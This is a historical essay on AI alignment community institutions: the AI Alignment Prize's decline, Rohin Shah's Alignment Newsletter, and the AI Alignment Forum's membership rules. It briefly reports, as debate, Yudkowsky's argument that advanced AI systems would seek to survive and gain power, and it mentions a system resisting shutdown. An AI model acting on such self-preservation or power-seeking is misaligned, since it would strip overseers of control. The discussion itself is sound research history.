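The decline was a little smaller than it appears from the numbers, because one person could submit several works in the early rounds. Johannes Treutlein, for example, entered a paper and three blog posts in the second. Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted participants in the third round and allowed only one entry per person in the fourth. Even so, entries fell from about five a week in the first round to fewer than one every two weeks in the last.

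After the third round, the organisers suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they gave people until the end of the year for the fourth. That round was more than twice as long as the third but drew about the same number of people. The extra time may have helped some writers finish larger projects, but lack of time was clearly not what kept most people away.

Slepnev later thought that the novelty had worn off. Mowshowitz had worried about this in March 2018, when the second round was running behind the first, and admitted that the organizers had not made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more money. The loss of novelty explains the timing well. The early rounds may also have used up a stock of unfinished drafts like Garrabrant's, which nobody could replace in three months. No one surveyed the entrants to check this.

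Discouragement would produce the same pattern. One entrant estimated that about 30 people who did not normally work on alignment had tried at first, then given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. The estimate is only the difference between the entry counts of the first and last rounds, but the entrant had felt the same way in the second round. Another reader suspected that amateurs did not want to compete with professionals who already had salaries. The second round's results fit this, since the only unaffiliated winner came last.

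Slepnev also thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. He thought nobody would do good safety work merely for a chance at $5,000, but that ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. Small sums might explain why the contest never became large, but not why it shrank, because the organisers' payments rose from less than $375 per entry in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. One commenter argued that the fall in entries should have corrected itself, since each remaining entrant had a better chance of winning. Slepnev replied that the prestige of winning falls along with the number of entries, which drives away still more people.

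A later contest gives some support to the idea that more money would have helped. AI Alignment Awards, whose results came out in 2023, offered main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and received 118 submissions. But far more people were interested in AI safety by then, so the larger prizes may have had little effect on the number of submissions.

### The end of the prize

In *Announcement*, the post with the results of the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form. The two joint first prizes in that round went to Demski and Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a sequence about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to Turner for a way of discouraging AI systems from causing large side effects. The organisers paid out twice the minimum they had promised.

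Slepnev suggested ending the prize, and the others agreed. He said he did not enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. A reader asked why they did not keep running the prize and cancel it if a round produced nothing worth rewarding. That would have cost little money, but somebody would still have had to read the entries and write to the entrants.

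Readers proposed several replacements. One wanted two prizes. The first, a conventional prize, would honour the best work and raise the field's prestige. The second would pay out whenever a good enough piece appeared, minus any salary or grant the writer had already received for it. This would have met much of the objection to Everitt and Hutter's award. Others wanted to pay experienced researchers to help beginners, though someone replied that most people who could do this already were. Kosoy offered about four hours a week and asked how to let newcomers know. By the end of the discussion, Slepnev had decided that beginners need small, gradual rewards more than a competition with a few large prizes, and that money for study and mentoring might do more good.

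In the same discussion, Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked people to pester him if he did not. They did so several times. A reader who had looked through his posts since January later asked whether the write-up had ever appeared, and nobody commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement could point to it.

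## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

The Alignment Newsletter helped readers keep up with new writing on AI alignment. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI in Berkeley, sent out the first public issue on 9 April 2018, eight days after the second round closed for the AI Alignment Prize, which paid people to write about alignment. That issue went to Shah and one test recipient. Over the next four years, he and a changing group of helpers read new papers and posts, summarised them and gave their opinions. According to the EA Forum page *Alignment Newsletter*, the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022.

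### How Shah made an issue

The idea for the newsletter came from a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns finding new research and sending it to one another. Shah was already collecting and summarising papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it every time. According to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he tried out the format inside CHAI for a little under two months before making it public, and committed to at least six months as long as most other people still found it valuable. He did both because he thought people had limited patience for new projects, and that a few failed newsletters would make them reluctant to subscribe to another.

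Shah found material through blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and a website that recommended new research papers. He entered each item in a spreadsheet under a category, and a script turned the latest entries into an email. The script reported an error if an item had an opinion but no summary.

He included in each summary only what the article's authors would agree with, and usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the article. He gave his own views in an opinion under a separate heading. He often showed both parts to the authors before publication, and they usually asked for only small corrections. In 2019 he considered the opinions the newsletter's key feature. People who write up an idea tend to think it important, so readers from other subfields benefit from the judgement of someone who did not do the work.

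Each issue opened with highlights, the items he thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. These were not necessarily the best items. He would probably not have highlighted a paper full of practical tricks for training systems on human feedback, even if it was excellent and had a large effect, because many researchers did not work with such systems.

### Issue 105

The first of two highlights in issue 105, from mid-2020, was David Roodman's study of the world's economic output since 10,000 BC, summarised by a contributor called Nicholas. Under exponential growth, output always takes the same time to double, but Roodman found that the doublings had come faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Roodman's curve similarly approached infinity near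 2047. Judged by his model, growth was surprisingly fast during the industrial revolution and surprisingly slow over the previous 30 years. Nicholas was unsure whether to trust the long trend or the last 70 years, which an ordinary exponential fits quite well. Shah thought that explosive growth was plausible "despite how crazy it initially sounds", but that some limit would eventually stop it.

The second highlight was a post by Alex Flint that tried to define optimisation, a word that many arguments about AI risk rely on. Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to fill an empty one, so it does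 not qualify. Shah thought this definition was significantly better than earlier attempts, and liked that it did not require a sharp line between an agent and its surroundings.

Shorter items followed, sorted by subject. In a post on abstraction, John Wentworth asked which details of a system people can ignore and still predict what it will do. Someone who types 3 + 4 into a calculator can predict that it will show 7 without knowing the exact voltages inside. In a paper on value learning, Daniel Brown and colleagues described a system that uses several demonstrations of a task. A person says which of each pair is better, and the system works out what goals would explain the rankings. It could test 100,000 possible goals in five minutes on an ordinary PC. The contributor who summarised the paper warned readers not to compare the system directly with methods that learn from demonstrations alone,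 since the rankings give it extra information.

In another paper, Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and colleagues used a more complicated simulated world to test Turner's prize-winning method of discouraging side effects. The method penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue other goals, on the theory that an action that leaves those abilities unchanged probably does little damage. One randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects. The system also learned its main task faster, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

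The issue also covered a talk by Asya Bergal on reasons to doubt that human-level AI would come soon, and two pieces by Daniel Kokotajlo. One was a web page listing 47 things that might happen before such AI exists. The other was a post on preparing people for the conversation in which someone decides whether to deploy a risky system. The next section covered AI strategy and policy.

Only two of the eight items described here were machine learning papers. A researcher who followed only the academic literature would have missed most of the other six, and someone who read only LessWrong would probably have missed the two papers.

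In his opinion on Bergal's talk, Shah wrote that claims about what neural networks fundamentally cannot do are almost always false, because a recurrent network, which feeds earlier results back into itself, can perform any computation. A reader on LessWrong objected that a network that stores its numbers with limited precision has a finite number of states, so it cannot match an ideal computer with unlimited memory. The correction was minor, since the reader shared Shah's general intuition, but anyone who read the issue only by email would have missed it.

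### Who read it

Shah reviewed the newsletter's figures in April 2019 and again in April 2021.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10 to 15% | about 4% |
| Number who opened it | about 450 | about 950 |
| Number who clicked | about 90 to 130 | about 100 |

The last row is calculated from the subscriber numbers and the percentages. The number of people opening an issue doubled, but the number clicking through to an article stayed about the same. Shah pointed out that he was by then covering fewer items and explaining them more fully, so readers had less need to click. Also, the keenest readers had probably subscribed first, as he had suggested in 2019.

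Early growth came in bursts. The announcement brought in 139 subscribers between the first and second issues. Another 112 joined over about a week in July 2018, after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed his favourite newsletters on Twitter. A mention on Slate Star Codex and LessWrong's curation of issue 13 together brought in 29. Curation seems to have had a larger effect on LessWrong, where issue 13 has 70 points and none of the first twelve issues has more than 16.

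Shah did not know who most of the subscribers were. He estimated in 2019 that even if most researchers in AI safety and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He looked up 25 at random. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he could not easily identify another five. Four belonged to the community concerned with such risks, and the rest included students, people at AI start-ups and a few sympathetic AI researchers. He was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter useful, because it relied on unexplained jargon and shared assumptions. He wondered whether some of them enjoyed feeling part of an elite that understood it. A second-year college student replied that this might be true of them, but that they also looked up whatever they did not understand and were slowly learning the field that way.

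One reader tried to explain the number of subscribers using the size of the effective altruism movement. He assumed the movement had about 10,000 members, 16% of whom put AI risk among their top priorities, and guessed that half of those were considering a career in the field. That gives 800 people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah would have guessed 100 to 200, though he acknowledged that there might be a large group he never met.

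### Whether it was worth the time

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue in the first year, or 700 to 800 hours in all. He would have spent some of that time reading and summarising papers anyway, and estimated that the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours to his work. That was about as long as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the papers and talks.

Shah thought the newsletter could help researchers follow work outside their own subfield, let newcomers learn without a mentor, and, through careful writing about current AI, improve the reputation of AI safety, CHAI and himself. He was confident only about the reputational benefit, which he said would not have justified the time on its own. He thought most of the value came from helping researchers follow other subfields. His evidence was that people in the field kept thanking him. He concluded that the newsletter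 was probably worthwhile, but that there was a real chance it was not.

A rough calculation supports him. If 150 researchers read the newsletter, the middle of his estimate, his extra hours come to between two and three per researcher over the year. The newsletter would have been worth his extra time if it saved each of them that much, beyond the time they spent reading it. Reading one paper that turned out to be irrelevant could easily take an afternoon. The calculation assumes that an hour of Shah's time was worth no more than an hour of theirs, and that they used the summaries to choose what to read.

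Shah had little else to go on because readers rarely responded. The list of issues on LessWrong, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), shows no comments for 34 of the first 52. One occasional commenter explained that most subscribers used email and would never see a comment, and that those who saw it might not care about the particular paper. He suggested giving each important paper its own page on the AI Alignment Forum, where people could discuss it and correct Shah's summary before the email went out. Shah doubted that many others would comment but thought it worth trying.

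His 2021 survey drew 66 responses, and people in the field were considerably more likely to answer than other readers. Respondents rated the newsletter and its parts on a scale from 1 ("Useless") to 5 ("This is amazing!").

| Part | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| As a source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
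| Long summaries, with a full issue on one topic | 3.88 |

The newsletter as a whole scored higher than any of its parts, probably because readers subscribed for different ones. The opinions, which Shah had called the key feature, scored lower than the regular summaries. The table is based on 66 answers from volunteers, so the small gaps in its lower half mean little. In their written answers, people most often said that the newsletter helped them stay up to date, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This fits what Shah had thought was the most important benefit, though he could not demonstrate it.

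### The spreadsheet, the podcast and the paid writers

Shah told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and sent out a list of changes every week. The spreadsheet was public and contained everything the newsletter had covered, along with a few other papers. Someone starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to choose what to read, and someone who came across a new paper could first search for its title. Shah used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought about a paper.

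The newsletter's spreadsheet kept arguments easy to find after people stopped discussing them, which the old LessWrong had not done. But in 2019 it contained no work from before 2018, and Shah admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. People who relied on the spreadsheet would therefore have seen less of MIRI's approach than of the machine learning methods he knew best. He later reduced the imbalance somewhat, for example with an issue on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings.

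Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded issues of the newsletter as a podcast, and Xiaohu Zhu translated it into Mandarin.

Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began writing summaries in autumn 2018, but by the next summer Shah had fallen behind. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), he reported a backlog of more than 100 articles, and issues were coming out only every other week. Reading papers had become less useful to him, and he was more optimistic about his other work. He had also developed his own views and thought he had become worse at seeing an article as its author did, so he wanted writers who disagreed with him and with one another. Applicants had to submit a sample summary and be likely to write at least 20.

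According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter had eight active summarisers by the end of September, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt took over publishing, and the newsletter became weekly again. Shah found the new writers easier to train than he had expected, but most of them stopped after writing a fair number of good summaries. By 2021, more than half of the nine contributors no longer wrote any, and Shah was again writing most of the content.

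He had come to want a different newsletter, so he did not recruit replacements. He distinguished between summaries that work as advertisements and those that work as explanations. An advertisement states a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it, while an explanation conveys the main insight so that they do not need to read the paper. Over time he wrote more explanations and covered fewer articles.

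His treatment of a DeepMind paper on training language models, in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #173* (2022), is an explanation of this kind. The paper asked how a developer with a fixed budget of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training data. Shah started from the fact that the computing power C needed for training grows in proportion to both the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of data D:

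C = k × N × D

If the best N grows as C^a and the best D as C^b, then a + b must equal 1, because N × D must grow in proportion to C. Earlier research had put a at 0.74, which meant that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. The new paper found a value near 0.5, so both should grow about 3.2 times. Shah wrote that people who extrapolated from recent progress should now expect advanced AI sooner, since the same computing power would achieve more. But one well-known forecast started from an estimate of the model size needed, and training a model of that size would now take more computing power than the forecast had assumed.

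Shah's explanation gave the paper's reasoning as well as its result, while an advertisement would have given only the result. Readers could follow the argument without opening the paper, but they also depended more on Shah to get it right.

### One man's opinions

In 2019 Shah worried that his newsletter could cause an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read it, so they might all believe a claim because it appeared there, and then become too confident in it because everyone else believed it too.

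Bayes' theorem shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher thinks a new method is as likely to work as to fail, and that an expert is twice as likely to praise a method that works as one that does not. One expert's praise doubles the odds that the method works from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If five experts judge the method independently and all praise it, the odds double five times, to 32:1, or 97%. But if all five are repeating what they read in the newsletter, the researcher has heard only one opinion and should stay at 67%.

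Shah was not very worried. He thought each issue contained too much for any single idea to spread through the field that way, unless it was a large idea that he repeated often. His example was his general opposition to how Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought about AI risk. Their view was still common among researchers, but this is weak evidence, because it shows only that he had not converted everybody. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a new approach just because others had, though they might give others' views too much weight. Smaller judgements, such as whether a paper in an unfamiliar subfield deserved attention, could spread more easily, since few readers would check them.

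His main precaution, apart from separating summaries from opinions, was to avoid harsh criticism. When a paper made a bad impression on him, he estimated a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He also did not want to alienate people. He put his strong criticisms in a version of the newsletter that only CHAI received, or raised them on the Alignment Forum, by email or in person.

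This protected authors from a hasty verdict, but it could have made readers too favourable towards the work they read about. If an editor publishes praise and mild doubts but holds back severe ones, readers who do not know about the policy will take his silence for approval. The internal version also kept some of Shah's objections from outsiders, the same problem Wei Dai had seen in private criticism of Christiano's approach. Shah conceded that the policy made him more likely to give wrong impressions and that disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, but he thought people could disagree elsewhere.

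One reader who answered Shah's question about cascades thought the risk was very low, because the opinions were clearly Shah's and not the authors', and because people in this field were unusually alert to the problem. Shah replied that newspaper readers also know who wrote an article and often believe it uncritically anyway. The same reader suggested that two contributors could write separate opinions on the same paper to show that the question was open. Issue 105 did this for Roodman's study, though Nicholas and Shah did not disagree much.

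Readers did argue when Shah took on a large and controversial claim. Issue 80, on why people might solve AI risk without extra help from those who worry about the distant future, has 95 comments on LessWrong, far more than any other issue. In January 2022 he also highlighted a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and set out at length the pessimistic case he had long opposed. In his summary, Yudkowsky argued that developers would keep improving AI until it could make plans that change the whole world, that selecting systems for this ability would not determine what they aimed at, and that most aims would give such a system reasons to survive and seek power. Ngo replied that a system might only describe a plan and leave people to carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that a plan people do not understand could kill them no matter who carried it out.

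By then, however, Shah's choice of articles had become more personal. He wrote in 2021 that he chose them partly for how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, that other researchers would have picked quite a different set, and that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field. He told readers not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work. His 2019 defence had dealt with opinions, which readers could see and question. They could not question his omissions in the same way, because even with this warning they could not tell which articles he had left out.

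### The last issues

After issue 171, which Miles released in audio on 23 January 2022, no issue appeared for more than five months. In issue 172, published on LessWrong in July, Shah apologised and explained that he had been very busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He had moved to DeepMind by then. He intended to continue but would not promise a weekly issue. Issue 173 followed on 21 July and is the last on LessWrong's list, though Shah did not say in it that the newsletter was ending.

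The causes were visible years earlier. At first Shah wanted to read many papers for his own education, so the newsletter took only four or five extra hours a week. By 2019 he knew the field better, so he had less need to read them and gained less from summarising them, and the extra time had risen to eight to ten hours. One reader had suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, paid for by a grant or by subscriptions. Shah replied that this would roughly double its length, and he did not expect people to read most of it. He also thought that a full-time researcher like him did more good by doing research.

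Several other people were summarising alignment work by the end of 2022. The posts LessWrong lists under Multicore and Shah's *Newsletters* (2020) include Quintin Pope's roundups of alignment papers and a machine learning safety newsletter from Hendrycks, who had contributed to Shah's newsletter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, supported a series of short summaries of forum posts. Between them, these series divided up the papers and posts that Shah had covered together.

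Jack Clark's newsletter about AI research in general, *Import AI*, was still appearing in 2025. Shah had wished he had studied it before starting his own. In issue 421, Clark covered a paper by MIRI researchers on technical ways to slow or stop AI progress, so some alignment work reached his readers too. The editors of the planned Alignment Journal want to use language models to flag errors, find suitable reviewers, and check reviewers' comments against what a paper contains. Shah had done much of his checking by sending authors a draft and asking whether he had understood them.

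## The AI Alignment Forum and its membership rules

The AI Alignment Forum is a discussion site for technical research on AI alignment. Anyone can read it, but only members can post or comment without review. It had about 50 to 100 members in both 2018 and 2021. The LessWrong team built it with the people behind the Agent Foundations Forum, the small mathematical site it replaced. According to the EA Forum, the team announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October.

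### Why the two teams shared a site

LessWrong already hosted technical work on alignment, and newcomers could learn from it because the discussions were open. But in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold wrote that researchers also had needs that a "semi-private forum" would meet better. When the team building the forum asked researchers, almost all said they would not take part in an open online forum because the comments on such sites are usually poor. Oliver Habryka, who led the team, also thought earlier alignment forums had failed because too few people used them. Many of the researchers he most wanted to attract already read LessWrong, and people rarely check several sites regularly. The team therefore ran both sites on the same code and database.

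The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have tried to bring researchers together through a conference or a journal. They now thought that an online forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review and help the field develop good standards. The revised FAQ, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), explained that a forum publishes immediately, lets readers rate quality by voting, and lets anyone share a post with a link. It added that a forum keeps the discussion in one place where newcomers can find it. In 2016, Anna Salamon had made the same argument for a single conversation, though not only about alignment.

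Voting is the part of the Forum that least resembles peer review. A journal referee agrees to read the whole paper and must give reasons for a verdict. Someone who upvotes a post may have read only the introduction, and the author cannot tell from the votes which steps of the argument anyone has checked.

On the day Arnold announced the beta, so many posts appeared that a reader asked whether this was the normal volume. Participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme had spent the day writing up their ideas. A similar day the year before had produced about two posts, and nobody had expected so many. The organisers published them together partly so that the participants would comment on one another's work, but they commented less than the organisers had hoped. Several readers would have preferred the posts to be spread out.

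Some LessWrong users disliked the new distinction between members and everyone else. The software marked Forum posts and votes with the Greek letter omega, and one user objected that every page showed who had been left out. "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us," he wrote. Another did not want to contribute to technical work on AI and asked for a way to hide it.

### How a comment reached the Forum

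Suppose a student with no connection to any research group finds a gap in a proof that a member has posted on the Forum. The software has automatically copied the post to LessWrong, where she has an account that also works on the Forum. She writes her objection under the LessWrong copy. Other LessWrong users can answer and vote on it immediately, but someone who reads the discussion only on the Forum does not see it.

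A member or moderator who thinks the comment is good enough can promote it, which makes it visible on the Forum too. The student can then answer members who reply to it there, earn Forum karma, and vote on anything on the Forum. She still cannot start a new discussion there or comment directly on other people's posts. The table shows the rules from the launch until August 2021.

| What a user could do | LessWrong user | Author of promoted writing | Member |
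|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a Forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on Forum posts and comments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reply on the Forum to comments on their own promoted writing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post or comment anywhere on the Forum | No | No | Yes |
| Promote other people's writing | No | No | Yes |

The student's comment now has two scores. The main one on LessWrong combines karma from both sites. The second counts only Forum karma and is the only one Forum readers see. A lively but mistaken objection might have 40 points on LessWrong and 3 on the Forum. A vote's weight on the Forum depended on the voter's Forum karma, so karma earned on other subjects gave no extra influence there.

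In the beta, only a few administrators could invite members. For the launch, the team planned to add a moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI who could also invite members, because researchers there knew the field and their colleagues better than the site's programmers did. In his launch notice for MIRI, Habryka wrote that the software would automatically recommend outsiders to the moderators if members often promoted their writing and gave it a lot of karma. A student without a job in the field could therefore become a member if members kept promoting and upvoting her comments on LessWrong.

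### What the first users wanted to read

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta and received 34 responses. It asked them to imagine a forum with one post a day and say how often they would want to see each kind of content. They answered on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 meant once a year, 2 meant once every three or four months, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

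| Kind of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research, typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with an uncertain connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
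| Typical forecasting of artificial general intelligence, with no special relevance to alignment | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The scale understates the differences, because a 4 stands for about ten times as many posts as a 2. Respondents therefore wanted far more new research than forecasting. But by 2021 one of the Forum's top-voted posts was "Are we in an AI overhang?", which argued that developers could already build far more powerful systems than they had. Tastes may have changed, or voters may have liked forecasting more than they expected.

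Respondents wanted almost as much machine learning research as theory, but the early Forum seems to have had much more theory. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) recommended six new Forum posts, five of them on decision theory, logic or games between idealised agents. MIRI naturally picked what interested its own researchers, but Rohin Shah, who worked on machine learning approaches at CHAI, noticed the same imbalance in 2019. He thought the last twenty or so Forum posts, apart from his own newsletter and his review of it, all came from one viewpoint, which he roughly identified with MIRI's. It emphasised extremely intelligent systems and exact mathematical goals, and he thought it gave too little weight to methods that still work when something is slightly wrong. He discussed his own ideas with colleagues in person instead, where outsiders could not follow.

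Shah also found written comments slow. During an argument about Alexander Turner's work on side effects, he and Turner switched to private messages, and Shah estimated that they understood each other about five times faster there. He later posted a summary. The founders had expected a forum to speed up criticism. It was probably faster than a journal, but it was slower than a private chat for two people who already knew the subject.

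The team also asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant it did not matter. The median was 3, the mean was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3, meaning they would contribute less. The survey cannot show how researchers outside this group, whom the Forum later had trouble reaching, felt about LessWrong.

### More posts than the forecast

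The 34 respondents also predicted their own writing. Their forecasts totaled 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about one post every five weeks and one comment every eleven days per person.

*Welcome & FAQ!* put the total near the Forum's third anniversary at about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The Forum had been open for a little under 1,040 days by the end of August 2021, so the forecast implied about 1,030 posts and 3,300 comments. The Forum had nearly twice as many posts as forecast and 2.7 times as many comments.

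But the forecast covered only those 34 people, while the totals cover everyone whose writing appeared on the Forum. The totals probably also include old posts from the Agent Foundations Forum and LessWrong posts that the team copied over during the beta. The respondents predicted their own output correctly if these and other people's contributions made up about half of the posts and almost two-thirds of the comments. Otherwise, they may have written much less than they expected. The totals alone don't show which happened, but they do show that the Forum avoided the shortage of writers that had troubled Arbital.

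According to the FAQ, the Forum had several hundred contributors but only 50 to 100 members. Most people whose work appeared there were therefore not members, as Habryka confirmed in 2021. Non-members could not post directly, but their work reached the Forum through promotion or because the team imported it.

### Peter Hase's applications

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), Peter Hase described his attempts to join. He was a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside machine learning systems. He applied twice in 2020 through a form on the site and heard nothing. Meanwhile, he and Owen Shen, a Forum member, were writing a review of interpretability research with summaries of 70 papers. In December, Shen asked a moderator about Hase's application. The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong and said the team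 could promote it from there. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Forum himself.

Hase applied a third time and again got no answer. Shen posted the review in April 2021 with Hase listed as a co-author, but Hase could not reply to comments on it. When Shen asked again, a moderator told him that they would not make Hase a member and that nobody was responsible for admissions. The plan for moderators from four organisations had not given applicants like Hase anyone to ask.

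Habryka apologised for much of this. The site let a post's main author reply to comments without being a member, but the team had forgotten to let co-authors do the same. He also explained that the application form was misleading. Hase had reasonably expected a decision after pressing "submit", but the moderators did not answer applications and kept them only to consult the next time they decided to invite people.

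Habryka's main defence was that members could promote anyone's writing as well as post their own. This made them more like a journal's editors than its authors, and few journals let people apply to be editors. Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and said the site should state it clearly. Habryka's argument is a good reason to be careful about who can promote writing, but a weaker reason to restrict posting, because the software could have let people post without letting them promote.

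Habryka also told Hase that the moderators had considered his record and decided he did not yet qualify. He added that they might have a blind spot, because interpretability work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science venues than work on agent foundations, so much of it appeared where the moderators did not look. He thought he might later feel silly for turning Hase down. Even without favouritism, a small group that chooses its own members will find it easiest to judge people who do the kind of work it already knows.

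### The case for a short list

Researchers had told the team they wanted a place where they could expect every post and comment to be worth reading. Habryka considered this almost the whole benefit of the Forum for them. Members could also assume that other members knew the basic arguments, so they did not have to explain, for example, why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. And they could send a colleague a link to a discussion without worrying about what strangers had written underneath.

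Someone who had helped design the Forum added that it is easier to open a site gradually than to close it later. If the quality of an open forum fell slowly, its managers would eventually have to take rights away from people who had done nothing wrong. He said the standard for membership was opaque because it was hard to know in advance who would be suitable. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but he now agreed that this was not working.

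Hase suggested trial memberships. Habryka had discussed them with researchers before the launch, and almost everyone expected people to be disappointed or angry when a trial ended without an invitation. Habryka remembered feeling that way after internships, even when he had known from the start that a job offer was unlikely. Hase accepted that trials might be unpleasant, but said he instinctively distrusted a community unwilling to try out new people.

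A queue in which administrators approved or rejected each submission would also have had problems. Authors might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that it had been rejected. Habryka estimated that giving reasons for every decision would take two or three full-time staff, and he thought that rejections without reasons would make people feel powerless. Under the existing system, writers at least got readers and replies on LessWrong, even if their posts weren't promoted to the Alignment Forum.

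Hase replied that people were already being turned down without reasons, because a post that nobody promoted stayed on LessWrong, and its author could not tell whether members had disliked it or never seen it. Hase argued that even one sentence of explanation would be an improvement, as long as people knew not to expect more.

### The case against it

Outsiders relied on Forum members to read LessWrong and promote their work. One member said they occasionally promoted a comment but had never promoted anyone else's post, and were surprised to hear members described as curators. According to Habryka, a few members did almost all the promoting. Outsiders whose work did not interest those few would have had to ask an administrator. Habryka received one or two such requests a month and said he could easily handle ten times as many, but Hase had not known he could ask.

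Academics were likely to find the arrangement especially strange. Hase did not want his review to appear only on LessWrong, because he and most newcomers thought of it as a site about rationality. He imagined telling other researchers about an excellent AI safety forum where they could post only by first posting on a rationality forum and hoping that a member would notice. He also worried that LessWrong's association with Scott Alexander, who had recently become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*, could help make AI safety a political issue. Habryka agreed that this was a real risk, but he had discussed it with many people before the launch and thought the forum's connection to LessWrong was still worthwhile.

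Habryka and Hase also disagreed about how the Forum compared with academic publishing. Habryka thought it was much easier to write a LessWrong post and ask for it to be promoted to the Forum than to get a paper into a journal, and that commenting on a published paper was close to impossible. Hase had found it easier to get a safety paper accepted at an AI conference and discuss it there than to join the discussion of his own review.

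Shah separated two questions that they had been mixing up. The Forum had clearly made alignment research easier for the public to read, but it was less obvious whether it had also made it easier for the public to contribute. Shah was a member himself, but before this discussion he had not thought of posting on LessWrong as a way to submit work to the Forum. He now believed that outsiders could contribute more easily than they could in academia, but that academics would not see it that way.

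The site did little to correct this impression. Visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box, but if they wrote something and then logged in without being members, the box and their text disappeared. Habryka called this a bug and promised to fix it. One member had never noticed the FAQ, although it was always on the front page. People often do not realise that they have misunderstood a site, so they have no reason to look for instructions, though another commenter thought confused users had only themselves to blame if they did not read the FAQ.

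Hase proposed giving the Forum a separate channel for new posters, so that members could pick out good work without going to LessWrong. Habryka still feared that an independent site would have too few users, and said his team was too small to run one.

### The rules of August 2021

During this discussion Habryka sketched a review queue that avoided the problem he had described, because rejected posts would still appear on LessWrong. The team had introduced it by August 2021. Under the rules in *Welcome & FAQ!*, non-members could post or comment from the Forum's pages. The submission appeared on LessWrong at once, and administrators decided within three days whether to accept it on the Forum too. If they rejected it, they had to give at least one sentence of explanation, as Hase had suggested. They could also see how people on LessWrong responded, and if several members were already discussing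 a post there, it probably belonged on the Forum.

Membership remained hard to get. The administrators normally offered it only after several members were excited to see a person's writing. Even excellent professional work on alignment was not enough. The FAQ advised people to produce a lot of good work on LessWrong and wait. It also said that an independent board, with representatives of the main research organisations and some independent members, oversaw major decisions.

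The queue addressed Hase's most practical complaint, since an outsider could now ask for a decision and be sure of getting one. He still would not have known what record an applicant needed. The AI Alignment Forum shows people who are not full members a notice with the same three-day limit and the same promise of a one-sentence response.

Later critics still thought the threshold was much too high. One said LessWrong was in practice the real alignment forum. Another, who could not post on the Forum, complained that decent but unremarkable posts about AI got lost among everything else on LessWrong. This critic wanted an intermediate site for long, unfinished work. The Agent Foundations Forum had once offered a few mathematicians something similar.

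### Trying peer review on the Forum

Even members could not count on careful criticism. In February 2021, Adam Shimi asked readers which posts deserved a proper review, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (adamShimi, 2021). Shimi, Collman and Perret then worked together to find out what peer review for alignment might look like, and collected the results in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. Their review of a post about what developers could do with a trillion times more computing power drew 21 comments, so forum readers were evidently willing to discuss a review once somebody had written one.

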